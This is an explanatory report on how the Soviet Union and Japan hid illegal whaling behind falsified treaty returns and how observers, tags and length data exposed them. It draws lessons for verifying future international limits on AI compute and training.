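# What hidden violations of environmental treaties teach about verifying AI agreements

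## What did these treaties require, and what would an AI agreement require?

Environmental treaties limit how much of a shared resource their members may take, or how much of a harmful substance they may make. Most depend heavily on members' reports of their own conduct. Since the Second World War, some states and companies have secretly broken the rules on whaling, fishing and the ozone layer while filing reports that looked compliant, some of them for decades. Biologists, atmospheric chemists and former insiders have since worked out how they did it. Their findings are newly useful because governments and AI companies are discussing international limits on artificial intelligence, and any such limit would need verification, a way for each party to judge whether the others are complying.

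### The three regimes

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling of December 1946 created the International Whaling Commission, in which member governments set the rules on species, seasons, areas and sizes. The original rules banned commercial hunting of right and grey whales, set a minimum length of 70 feet for blue whales and capped the Antarctic catch at 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. One unit equaled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Each government collected figures from its own fleet and sent them to a statistics bureau in Sandefjord, Norway. The rules also required two inspectors on every factory ship, a large vessel that processes carcasses at sea, but the ship's own government appointed and paid them. In practice, the inspectors' reports were another declaration, meaning a party's own account of what it has caught,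 produced, owned or done.

Fishing has no single treaty of this kind. Regional bodies each cover a stretch of ocean or a group of species. One is the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, and another manages the waters around Antarctica. Members agree on a total catch for a stock, divide it into national quotas, and add rules on gear, seasons and closed areas. Each ship's captain keeps a logbook, and the state whose flag the ship flies adds up the logbooks and reports the total to the regional body. Some bodies also require inspections in port or observers who sail with the ship and record its catch, so bodies differ a good deal in how much they rely on declarations. A ship can also avoid a body's rules by registering in a country that never joined.

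The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers once put into refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. It began with a freeze and a planned halving. Later amendments turned this into a full phase-out of CFCs, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. Every state in the United Nations has joined. Each sends annual figures to a secretariat in Nairobi, which has no power to enter a factory uninvited. The figures follow set definitions:

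production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

consumption = production + imports − exports

Feedstock is a chemical that a factory makes to turn into another chemical. Countries subtract feedstock and destroyed chemicals from the amount they make, so a country that makes 1,000 tonnes, destroys 50 and converts 700 reports production of 250 tonnes. If it imports 30 tonnes and exports 80, its consumption is 200 tonnes. The country supplies every number in this calculation, and usually gets them from the companies.

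### Concealment, and what can reveal it

States can miss treaty obligations openly, by mistake, or in secret. In a case of open noncompliance, Russia warned the other parties to the Montreal Protocol in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The parties responded with a new timetable and foreign money to close the plants. Honest errors are more common, such as when a customs officer enters a gas under the wrong code or a ministry counts the same figures twice. In a concealed violation, a state or company breaks a rule and reports that it complied. Soviet whaling fleets killed almost 180,000 whales that were left out of the figures Moscow sent abroad, and factories kept making the gas CFC-11 after declared global production had ended.

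This report focuses on concealment because the usual remedies for violations don't address it. Money and extra time help a government that admits it is having trouble, and better forms and training reduce mistakes. But a liar chooses a false figure that fits the rule, so even a careful reading of the submitted report won't reveal the lie unless the liar has been clumsy. It also matters whether a state is deceiving other states or a company is deceiving its own government, which then passes on the false figure in good faith.

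A rented flat illustrates the alternatives to trust. Suppose the lease allows two people, and each January the tenant signs a declaration that two people live there. The water company's meter, which the tenant doesn't control, records enough water for five. That reading is an independent signal, meaning evidence about a party's activity that the party neither produces nor controls. It proves little by itself, since the tenant may take long baths or have a leaking pipe, but it gives the landlord a reason to visit. The visit is an inspection, and it could settle the matter, unless the tenant has a week's notice and moves the three extra people out beforehand. If they moved in during February and the landlord finds them in October, the detection lag is eight months.

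### What AI developers build and use

Modern AI runs on specialised chips that do a great many simple calculations at once. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the electricity, cooling and fast internal wiring that the chips need. "Compute" means both this computing capacity and the amount of calculation used for a task. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation.

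A training run is the computation that creates or changes a model. The computer feeds the model text or other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its predictions improve. Researchers estimate the size of the main phase of training with a rule of thumb: six FLOP for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would take

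6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A leading chip of 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, so 20,000 of them would need about 87 days. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers or actions. Deployment means putting the model to use, either for the public or only inside the company that made it.

People who propose limits on AI care about what a model can do, but capability is hard to measure from outside. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains why so many proposals regulate computing power instead. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, need a great deal of it, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments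 can withhold. Few companies have enough chips to train frontier models, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

An agreement that limits a proxy can fail even when parties report that proxy honestly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has good reason to want a limit that works, because it expects powerful AI to kill everyone if companies build it under current conditions. Yet MIRI's *Summary* of its own research on verification describes training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. As algorithms improve, later models can match earlier ones with fewer FLOP, so a fixed threshold restricts capability less and less. Whaling quotas had a similar problem. They were counted in blue whale units, which reflected how much oil a carcass would yield, so a fleet could stay within its quota while wiping out one species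 after another.

### AI agreements in December 2026

No treaty limits how much compute anyone may use to train AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, instead commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The two leading AI powers have got as far as talking. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a communication channel for incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). At the time, neither government had made clear which incidents would warrant using the channel, or what each would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Within a week, Donald Trump was turning down calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China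 on AI safety*, 2026). The talks continued, however, and before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to share testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That promise would be very hard for outsiders to check, because a rival cannot see whether an officer weighed a decision or merely clicked to approve it.

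Domestic rules do not cap training either. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, but it may train a model ten times larger the following year. California and New York require declarations from developers, in the form of published safety frameworks and reports on their models' capabilities and risks, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026 by a Washington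 think tank, found that countries and US states disagree on key definitions and on scope. This disagreement is a significant obstacle. The Montreal Protocol's reports are meaningful only because every party calculates "production" in the same way.

Pressure for something firmer has come from inside the industry. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures in its first days and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argue that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request is that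 the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask any company to slow down now, and they acknowledge that the world lacks these tools today.

Amodei went further in the autumn. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on safety can keep up. Then Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation in November on five principles:

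- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models faster and faster
- pacing the frontier of AI as a whole

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His proposed speed limit would be a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that cites Reuters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei is proposing a domestic law that would bind the company he heads, and he concedes that such advocacy has brought accusations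 of regulatory capture, the bending of rules to suit the firms under them. Coordination with China is a separate step in his September plan.

### What a verifier would have to check

An AI agreement might set its limit in FLOP, in days of waiting, or in a measure of the model itself, such as perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. With any of these limits, the parties would have to check some combination of compute, training runs and deployment.

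Verifying compute means establishing how many advanced chips exist, where they are and who controls them. This is the part of an AI agreement most like counting whales or tonnes of gas. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one system under discussion, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company supplying the compute would confirm the notification before granting access. The supplier would then be a check on the developer, but several of the largest developers own their data centres, so for them the supplier and the developer are the same firm. The Board concludes that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

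A complete list of chips would not show what the chips are doing. Most chips that can run a model can also train one, as MIRI points out, so an owner who claims to be doing only inference may be carrying out a forbidden training run. Evidence of training is also short-lived. Whalers had to dispose of carcasses, and a leaked gas stays in the air for decades, but a finished training run leaves only a file that fits on a few hard drives and whatever logs the owner chose to keep.

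Deployment raises different problems, because a lawfully trained model can still be put to a forbidden use, and the use that worries Amodei most takes place in private. Anthropic's 14-day wait governs what the company does with a new model on its own computers, possibly before any customer has seen it. To check whether a company had followed such a rule, an outsider would need to know when the model was finished and what its first tasks were, and at present both facts are in the company's own records.

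## How did the Soviet Union hide the killing of almost 180,000 whales?

The Soviet Union signed the whaling convention in 1946 and began secretly breaking it in the Antarctic season of 1948–49. In the previous two seasons, Norwegians had been aboard the *Slava*, its only Antarctic factory ship. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) says the illegal catches did not start sooner because the Norwegians were there. For more than twenty years after they left, everyone who counted the catch answered to the Soviet state.

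The country eventually ran seven factory fleets and several shore stations. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014), in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that these killed 534,119 whales and that the government left 178,726 of them out of its returns. The tables in the same paper give a slightly smaller gap, 177,130, and this is a net figure. If one takes each species in each ocean separately, the returns omitted about 190,000 whales that the fleets had killed and included about 13,000 that they had not. The Antarctic figures contain both kinds of falsehood:

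| Soviet Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

### Why the fleets broke the rules

Whaling was a state industry, and the State Planning Committee in Moscow set production targets for each month, year and five-year period. A crew that met its target earned a 25% bonus, which rose to 60% if it beat the target by a fifth. Captains who fell short risked demotion. Planners often based the next year's target on what the fleet had just produced, so a good season made the following one harder. In 1961–62 the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet had a target of 128,500 tonnes and produced almost 142,000. The ministry then raised the target to 138,150 tonnes, and the fleet produced almost 154,000.

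These tonnes measured the weight of the whales killed, which crews estimated from the whales' length, rather than the oil or meat produced. A fleet therefore got full credit for a carcass that had rotted on the way to the factory ship, even if the crew measured it and threw it back into the sea. The industry also didn't need to make a profit, because the state covered its costs.

Legal whaling could not meet these targets for long. In 1966 the national inspectors with the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet in the North Pacific calculated that the fleet had broken the rules in killing 4,391 of its 6,006 whales, and it still missed its target. Two years later the same fleet received two coded telegrams at the same time. One, from a vice-minister of fisheries, warned it to stop killing undersized sperm whales, while the other, from different officials, asked for an extra 12,000 tonnes. The inspectors threatened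 the captains with penalties, and for three days the catch fell to zero. The ministry then instructed the inspectors and the fleet's managers to work together to meet the plan.

The Soviet government itself was deceiving other countries, so whaling captains had no need to hide illegal catches from Moscow. At a whaling meeting there in 1961, officials presented data showing that 60% of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken in violation of the rules.

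### True records at home, false returns abroad

Planners and biologists needed to know what the fleets had really caught, so the crews recorded it carefully. Each whale had a two-sided form called a "whale passport". The catcher boat's crew filled in the front with the species, the harpooner's name, and the time and position of the kill. On the factory ship, scientists measured the carcass and filled in the back with its sex, length, blubber thickness, stomach contents and any sign of pregnancy or milk. A seaman entered a shorter version in a journal on deck. After the voyage, the scientists, production managers and inspectors each wrote reports. The authorities classified all these records as secret, along with doctoral dissertations that used the data, and the rules required the research institutes to destroy the passports within months. A company hiding a training run would probably need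 accurate internal records too, because its engineers use logs to find faults and its accountants need to track spending.

Falsification was an editing job. The work fell mainly to the inspector and to an officer known as the Engineer of Whaling, who otherwise plotted the day's catches on a map. From interviews with former whalers and biologists, Ivashchenko and colleagues reconstructed how the two men "cleaned" the figures every day or week:

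- They deleted protected species, or turned them into fin, sei or minke whales, which were usually legal.
- They deleted calves, nursing mothers and whales far below the minimum length. If a whale was only a little short, they added half a metre or a metre.
- They deleted whales of legal species that the fleet had killed in closed areas or out of season.

The Soviet Union reported a few infractions to make its whaling returns look realistic. In *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, Alfred Berzin (2008) says the ministry dictated even these, including how many small whales and nursing females to report, usually 5%. Berzin was a biologist who sailed with the fleets and ran the marine mammal laboratory in Vladivostok, and his memoir was published after his death. Its editors correct several of his catch totals, so the memoir is more reliable on what people did than on how many whales they killed.

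The ministry then combined the figures from all the fleets. Dmitriy Tormosov, a former whaling biologist and inspector, recalled that fleets sometimes sent false data straight to the bureau in Norway. Ivashchenko and colleagues think this is less likely, because somebody had to make sure the combined total stayed within the quota.

Some of the alterations were crude. At the shore stations in the Kuril Islands, Berzin writes, staff added two or three small sperm whales together and entered them as one large male. On the *Dalniy Vostok* in 1967, inspectors found blue whales recorded as fin whales and single right whales recorded as two humpbacks. Overstating a whale's length also caused problems with the Soviet plan, which credited weight by length, so crews compensated by recording some large whales as shorter than they were. They did not change the other measurements, so some whales' recorded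 proportions did not match their recorded length.

Even some of the secret reports were false. In *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell compared three reports on the *Dalniy Vostok*'s 1967 season. The production report listed 4,785 whales, all of them fin, sei, humpback or sperm. The scientists and inspectors had counted 5,097, including 132 right whales, 124 gray whales and 43 blue whales that the production report omitted. The three researchers trust the higher count, partly on the advice of people who had been there, but they can't explain why anyone falsified a document that was already secret. A foreign government that had obtained only the production report would have had the wrong numbers, even though the document was genuine.

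The inspectors were in no position to stop any of this. The ministry that ran the fleets paid them, and they also received the production bonuses. Those on the *Dalniy Vostok* described their main task as helping to fulfil the plan while reducing violations. A few did try. In 1968 an inspector with the *Vladivostok* fleet cabled Moscow that it was killing bowhead whales, a protected species, and asked the captain to leave the area. The captain carried on for two weeks until the ministry ordered him to stop. The same inspector's report lists 869 illegally caught whales but only 91 fines, totalling 1,540 roubles, less than half of an average whaler's basic annual salary.

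At sea, the main danger was being seen by a foreign ship. Berzin was aboard the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* when a Norwegian catcher approached while illegally killed humpbacks were floating at the stern. The crew hauled the whales onto the deck, but their long white fins were even easier to recognise there, so the crew opened the boilers to hide everything in steam. Afterwards, the fleet's leaders decided to fit steam pipes beside the ship's name and home port so that nobody could identify the ship next time. On the voyage home, officers told the crew what to say if anyone asked about the catch.

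### The whales that nobody killed

The Soviet Union reported almost 8,000 more Antarctic fin whales than it killed, although a fleet with a quota would normally want to report too few. In the North Pacific, it likewise reported 11,363 sei whales but killed 7,698. The most likely reason is that the reported catch had to account for the oil and meat in the ships' holds. Otherwise, an outsider could have tried a mass balance, a check that what goes into a system equals what comes out plus what is stored, and found more oil than the reported whales could have yielded. Reporting an illegally caught blue whale as a legal fin whale kept a large carcass in the records, and the 1967 inspectors described this substitution.

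That evidence comes from one fleet, and Ivashchenko and Clapham still consider the reasons unclear. A mismatch with internal production targets would have required different adjustments from a mismatch with exports, and nobody has shown which mismatch the editors were responding to. The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey has suggested another motive. The bureau in Norway closed the Antarctic season when reported catches reached the limit, so inflated reports could have sent other nations' fleets home early and left the Soviet fleets to hunt without competitors or witnesses.

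Ivashchenko and Clapham looked briefly at the data and doubt that the over-reporting was large enough for this. The arithmetic supports them. Two fin whales counted as one blue whale unit, so the whole surplus comes to about 4,000 units over several decades, while the limit for a single season was often around 15,000. False reports concentrated in one season might have mattered more, but no one has shown that this happened.

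### How the returns damaged the rules

The commission used members' catch figures to judge which whales needed protection. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets were killing large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reporting large males in their place. Undersized whales made up 72% of the *Dalniy Vostok*'s catch in 1967 and 86% of the *Vladivostok*'s, according to the scientists aboard. Other governments saw only the false reports and concluded that whalers were taking too many males. To relieve the pressure on males, the commission encouraged the hunting of smaller females by lowering the minimum length to 30 feet (9.2 metres) in 1972, from 38 feet according to Ivashchenko and Clapham, or 35 feet according to the study of North Pacific catches. This weakened protection for females, which the fleets had already depleted and on which the population's recovery depended.

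A false catch total makes a population look healthier than it is. The false sex ratio did further harm, because such data can lead honest regulators to do the opposite of what they intend. The false ratio also affected nations that obeyed the rules, since the new limit applied to them too.

The blue whale unit did damage of its own, and it would have done so had every return been true. Governments introduced it in 1931 to restrain the production of whale oil, and the commission kept it as the basis for conservation. Suppose that in one season the fleets take 3,000 blue whales and 24,000 fin whales, which makes 15,000 units. Some years later they take 500 blue whales, 20,000 fin whales and 27,000 sei whales, at six sei whales to the unit:

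500 + (20,000 ÷ 2) + (27,000 ÷ 6) = 15,000 units.

The total hasn't changed, although blue whales may have nearly vanished and the fleets have moved on to smaller species. A captain who met one of the last blue whales also had a strong reason to shoot it, because one chase yielded as much oil as six sei whales.

The commission's scientists wanted a separate limit for each species. Members began discussing the idea in 1956, with Norway and the Netherlands strongly opposed, and adopted it for the North Pacific in 1971 and the Antarctic in 1972. By then, said the biologist Sidney Holt, "there were hardly any 'BWUs' [blue whale units] left in the ocean." The legal limits had also been too high for years, partly because Dutch scientists kept disputing the evidence that whale populations were declining. Soviet cheating made a bad system much worse, but the populations would have fallen even without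 the cheating.

### What other governments could see

From 1959 to 1962 the Soviet Union promised to take no more than 3,000 units a season, 20% of the Antarctic limit, while doubling its Antarctic fleets from two to four. Two fleets could easily have caught that quota, so the other two had no declared purpose. The mismatch grew as the commission cut the limit. In 1966–67 the country had three Antarctic fleets and a quota of 1,067 units, and the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* alone killed baleen whales equal to 1,018 units.

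Foreign governments could count Soviet factory ships without Soviet help. A fleet too large for its declared catch is like an AI company that owns far more chips than its declared work requires. But spare capacity can have an innocent explanation, and people expected Soviet industry to be wasteful. The whaling historians Tønnessen and Johnsen calculated that the Soviet Union spent 2.4 times as much on producing whale oil as it would have spent on buying it. They had divided the cost of the fleets by the falsified catch figures, so the false reporting created the apparent inefficiency that seemed to explain the extra ships.

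The Soviet statistics were also strange. In the early 1960s the commission asked three independent scientists, Holt among them, to assess the Antarctic stocks. They relied heavily on catch per unit of effort, such as the number of whales a boat kills in a day, which falls as whales become scarcer. Every other nation's figures showed a steady decline in both this measure and the average length of the whales caught. The Soviet figures, Holt recalled, were "all over the place". Alexei Solyanik, the most celebrated Soviet whaling captain, told him at a commission meeting that the scientists shouldn't waste much time on them. The three excluded most of the Soviet data from their analysis, which protected their calculations but didn't explain why the data were bad.

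Whale lengths were weaker evidence against the Soviet Union in particular, because other whalers also exaggerated them. In 1964, the commission's scientists complained that suspiciously many whales in several parts of the world were reported at or just above the legal minimum length.

Two tags gave a more specific clue. Biologists fired numbered metal tags into living whales and waited for whalers to return them, to learn where the animals travelled. The Soviet fleets returned two that they said came from a sperm whale and a fin whale, but biologists had fired both into humpbacks. The editors aboard could change the species in their own records but not in the biologists' tagging records, which made the tagging records an independent signal. In 1965 the Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough drew attention to the tags and suggested that someone was making unreported catches, without naming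 the country. Returning the tags was probably an oversight, and a more careful fleet would have thrown them overboard.

By then the humpbacks had nearly disappeared. Those that feed south of Australia and New Zealand in summer migrate past both countries, where shore stations hunted them. The *Slava* and the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* killed almost 25,000 humpbacks in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. All Soviet fleets together caught 12,945 in the 1959–60 season, according to the editors of Berzin's memoir. Two and a half humpbacks counted as one unit, so the catch came to 5,178 units, far above the Soviet Union's own limit of 3,000 for all species combined. The shore stations ran out of whales and closed. In 1963 the commission "took note" of a very sharp rise in humpback deaths. Large illegal catches were the only plausible cause, but according to Ivashchenko and Clapham, nobody opened an investigation.

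### Why nobody made an accusation

Many people suspected the Soviet fleets of breaking the rules. The British whaler H. K. Salvesen tried to organise a boycott of a commission meeting in Moscow in the 1950s, after reports that Soviet ships were hunting out of season. Reports of similar sightings circulated informally and in unpublished committee papers. The Soviet delegation said that ships seen whaling too early or too late were training their harpooners in the tropics.

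Soviet diplomats had also made themselves hard to criticise by often voting for lower catch limits until the early 1960s. They once expressed surprise that seven countries had objected to a reduction. At meetings in Norway in 1960, Norwegian whalers said the Soviet Union favoured restrictions because it ignored them, so the rules restrained only its competitors. The whalers were right, but Norway did not repeat the accusation at the commission.

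One obstacle to exposing the killing was that each government reported its own ships' infractions, and the convention had no channel for reporting another country's. Whaling countries resisted attempts to create one. Several had reasons to avoid scrutiny; Japanese whalers, for example, were also falsifying records. The Soviet delegation helped delay an international observer scheme until 1972.

Fear that the convention would collapse mattered at least as much. Norway and the Netherlands had already left it for a time in a dispute over national quotas, so everyone knew this was possible. An accusation might have driven out the Soviet Union, which had one of the largest whaling industries, and ended any hope of an agreement on quotas. Without proof of the scale, other governments would have been risking the whole treaty over what they took for ordinary poaching. Their caution was reasonable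 if the hidden catch was small, but nobody investigated, so they never learned that in some seasons it was larger than the declared catch.

The case of the *Olympic Challenger* suggests that politics was the greater difficulty. This factory ship, owned by the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, operated outside the commission in the early 1950s. Japan's delegation gave the commission documents proving that the ship had killed whales at forbidden times and in forbidden places. Members could evidently gather and present evidence when the offender was not a member that could leave the treaty.

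### The disclosure of 1993

In November 1993 Alexey Yablokov, a biologist and adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, told a conference of marine mammal scientists in Galveston, Texas, that the Soviet Union had run a vast illegal whaling campaign. His disclosure came about 45 years after the campaign began. Soviet whaling had ended in 1987 and the Soviet Union had dissolved in 1991, so there was no longer a fleet to stop or a Soviet government to hold responsible.

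The speech would have been much less useful without the records. The rules required the institutes to destroy their whale passports, but Tormosov had secretly kept more than 57,000 of them, covering 15 years of whaling and mostly from the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* fleet. He told interviewers that he thought burning them would be an unacceptable waste of original data. Other biologists had taken similar personal risks, while some of the officials who had promoted the illegal hunt destroyed what records they could. After the speech, several former Soviet scientists worked with Western colleagues to replace the false figures, correcting them whale by whale where the passports survived.

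Researchers corrected most of the Antarctic catch record first. They did not correct the North Pacific record until 2013, after formerly secret reports were found in Russian public archives. Ivashchenko and colleagues still had no true sperm whale figures for the *Dalniy Vostok*'s 1963 season and a few others, so they estimated those catches from how much the fleets had under-reported in other years.

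## Did observers on ships and tests in markets expose false whaling reports?

The whale passports came to light only after Soviet whaling had ended. While it continued, the International Whaling Commission responded to suspicions of cheating mainly with a plan to put foreign observers aboard the factory ships. Norway proposed the plan in the mid-1950s, but the first observers under the International Observer Scheme did not sail until 1972.

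### Why the scheme took so long

Procedural rules kept the proposal off the commission's agenda until 1957. Norway and the Netherlands then left the convention in the dispute over quotas, and the Soviet delegation refused to discuss observers while any Antarctic whaling country remained outside. After the five countries concerned signed an agreement on quota shares in June 1962, the Soviet delegation wanted to wait until all five had ratified it. Alexander Ishkov, the Soviet fisheries minister, had also insisted that observers on Soviet ships come only from communist countries.

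In October 1963 the five governments did sign the *Agreement Concerning An International Observer Scheme for Factory Ships*. Each would nominate observers, and the commission would appoint at least one to every Antarctic fleet. The observer would rank as a senior officer, inspect all catch records and check the species, size, sex and number of the whales, but would have no power to interfere. The observer would have to show any report of infractions to the ship's manager and the national inspector, and their comments would go to the commission with the report.

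This version never operated. The Soviet Union demanded new quota shares first. Japan had spent heavily on foreign fleets to get their quotas, and it refused to reopen talks on shares until everyone had accepted rules for the observers and a catch limit. The agreement lapsed after the 1965–66 season. Governments then argued over whether one scheme should cover both ships and shore stations, and the commission's slow procedure for amending its rules took several more years.

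Some of the Soviet objections would have been reasonable from an honest government, since a country might well refuse observers if its competitors had none. The motive is clearer in a secret Soviet report from 1961, quoted by Ivashchenko and Clapham, which predicted that under international inspection humpbacks would "disappear from the catch completely". The delay let the Soviet Antarctic fleets keep taking more than twice their quota. In each of the last four seasons before observers arrived, they were allowed less than 1,000 blue whale units and took between 2,134 and 2,674.

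### What the observers missed

Under the 1972 scheme, Japan and the Soviet Union placed observers on each other's whaling fleets, and each government paid the observers it had nominated. Japan was also buying whale meat from Soviet ships at sea, so a Japanese observer who reported a serious breach might have deprived his own country's industry of a supplier.

Two Japanese observers joined the Soviet fleets in the North Pacific in June 1972. S. Imazeki supervised Japanese factory ships for his government, and M. Mizuno was an officer on one. Between July and September, one or both of the fleets killed 17 blue whales, a species that had been fully protected there since 1966. Five were killed on the same day at the same position, including one 24 metres long. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell found these catches in a table in the fleets' own scientific report and described them in *New data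 on Soviet blue whale catches in the eastern North Pacific*. Imazeki and Mizuno had told the International Whaling Commission about eight undersized fin and sei whales, and the commission recorded that observers had reported "no serious infractions". Nobody has established whether either man saw a blue whale, and both could have missed them because one person cannot watch a deck day and night.

According to Ivashchenko and colleagues, Y. A. Mikhalev and two other researchers told the commission's scientists in 2009 how the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet had cheated in the Antarctic. The crew would kill three minke whales and report two larger ones. They called the missing animals "green whales". They also reported "air whales", which existed only on paper, to meet a target for some area or to account for the products in the hold. When an illegal whale was on its way to the factory ship, officers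 sometimes invited the Japanese observer to a cabin for food and a great deal of vodka. Some observers knew what was happening and ignored it.

These violations stayed hidden for more than thirty years even though an observer was aboard. *Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, a note by Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues to the same scientists, blamed the choice of observers, who came from countries with a stake in the whaling they were inspecting.

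Even so, the observer scheme probably saved many whales. Large-scale illegal catches stopped in 1972, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham, and the corrected Soviet figures for the North Pacific contain no blue whales after that year. But blue whales were already so scarce that the Soviet fleets there found only seven in 1971, so the observers were not the only reason the blue whale catches ended.

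Observers with no stake in the industry had trouble too. From 1976 to 1986 Michael Tillman supervised a US programme that sent two American biologists, both fluent in Japanese, to Japan's shore stations. Tillman recalled that the whalers sent them to stations hundreds of miles from the right one and lied about when catches would arrive, and that the two were lucky to see half the landings in a season. The biologists depended on the whalers to tell them where and when to be. An inspector at a data centre would have the same problem if only the company knew when a training run was starting.

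### Suspiciously many whales of legal length

Researchers can also test older catch reports by comparing them with reports made after observers arrived. Until 1972 the commission banned the killing of sperm whales shorter than 11.6 metres. Adult males are much longer than that, but most females are not. While working through the true Soviet figures, Yulia Ivashchenko noticed that Japan's reported lengths looked nothing like them, as Clapham (2015) recounts in *What's the Catch?*, a short article for the US fisheries service.

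*What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) compares the whale lengths that Japan's factory fleets officially reported in the North Pacific with those in secret Soviet reports. It covers 1968–69 and 1973–74 but not 1970–72, for which there were no reliable Soviet measurements. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) makes the same comparison for the Southern Hemisphere, using records that Tormosov had saved from the *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* fleet. The table shows how many of the females were at least 11.6 metres long.

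| Female sperm whales | Before observers | After observers |
|---|---|---|
| North Pacific, Japanese returns | 1,525 of 1,568 (97.3%) | 96 of 821 (11.7%) |
| North Pacific, secret Soviet records | 824 of 12,578 (6.6%) | 116 of 4,366 (2.7%) |
| Southern Hemisphere, Japanese returns | 5,686 of 5,799 (98.1%) | 152 of 1,665 (9.1%) |
| Southern Hemisphere, *Yuriy Dolgorukiy* | 153 of 5,536 (2.8%) | 171 of 4,153 (4.1%) |

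The gap can't be due to Japanese crews hunting in places with larger females. In August 1969 two Japanese fleets and the Soviet *Slava* were working the same part of the eastern North Pacific. The Japanese reported 461 females, 454 of them legal, while the *Slava* killed 250, of which eight were legal. Another innocent explanation would be that the Japanese crews picked out the larger females, but three Soviet fleets had already hunted there that season, and their scientists complained that the remaining whales were scattered and skittish.

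It is harder to rule out that the Japanese fleets picked out large whales, but Soviet crews earned bonuses by weight, so they also had a strong reason to do this. The Japanese fleets still reported seven to nine times as many legal-sized females as the Soviet fleets for each day a catcher boat worked in 1968 and 1969.

One pattern in the Southern Hemisphere returns also looks false, even without Soviet data. Before 1972, Japan reported 16 females between 11.1 and 11.5 metres long and 5,133 between 11.6 and 12.0 metres. No gunner on a moving boat could judge a swimming whale's length that precisely. Whalers everywhere sometimes "stretched" a whale they had misjudged, reporting it as longer than it was, but these figures would mean that they stretched nearly the whole catch.

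Both studies attribute the fall after 1972 to the observers, but the commission cut the minimum length to 9.2 metres in the same year, so the fall is weaker evidence of falsification than it looks. From then on, a crew that caught an 11-metre female had no reason to misreport its length, and an honest crew that had been sparing such whales would have started to take them. Separating the two effects would require a season in which only the observers or only the limit had changed. The case for falsification therefore depends mainly on the comparison with Soviet catches and the cluster of reported lengths just above the old limit.

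The lengths also don't show whether Japan left whales out of its totals. Toshio Kasuya, a Japanese biologist who worked on the factory ships, told Ivashchenko and Clapham that the numbers were probably right but the lengths were certainly altered. He also said the biologists aboard were not allowed to measure the whales.

Governments had grounds for suspicion. In 1965 the commission noted "massive evidence" that whalers were breaking the size limit on a large scale, but it named no country and took no action. Japan and others were also getting oddly little oil per whale, a sign that the animals were smaller than reported. In 1983 three scientists questioned the whale lengths Japan had reported for the north-western Pacific, but they had no reliable figures to compare them with. Soviet files eventually supplied them, and the comparison appeared 46 years after the 1969 catches. A verifier of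 an AI agreement could similarly compare companies that run the same chips. If one reported far less training than the others from the same hardware, it would have to explain why.

### Counting whales from meat on sale

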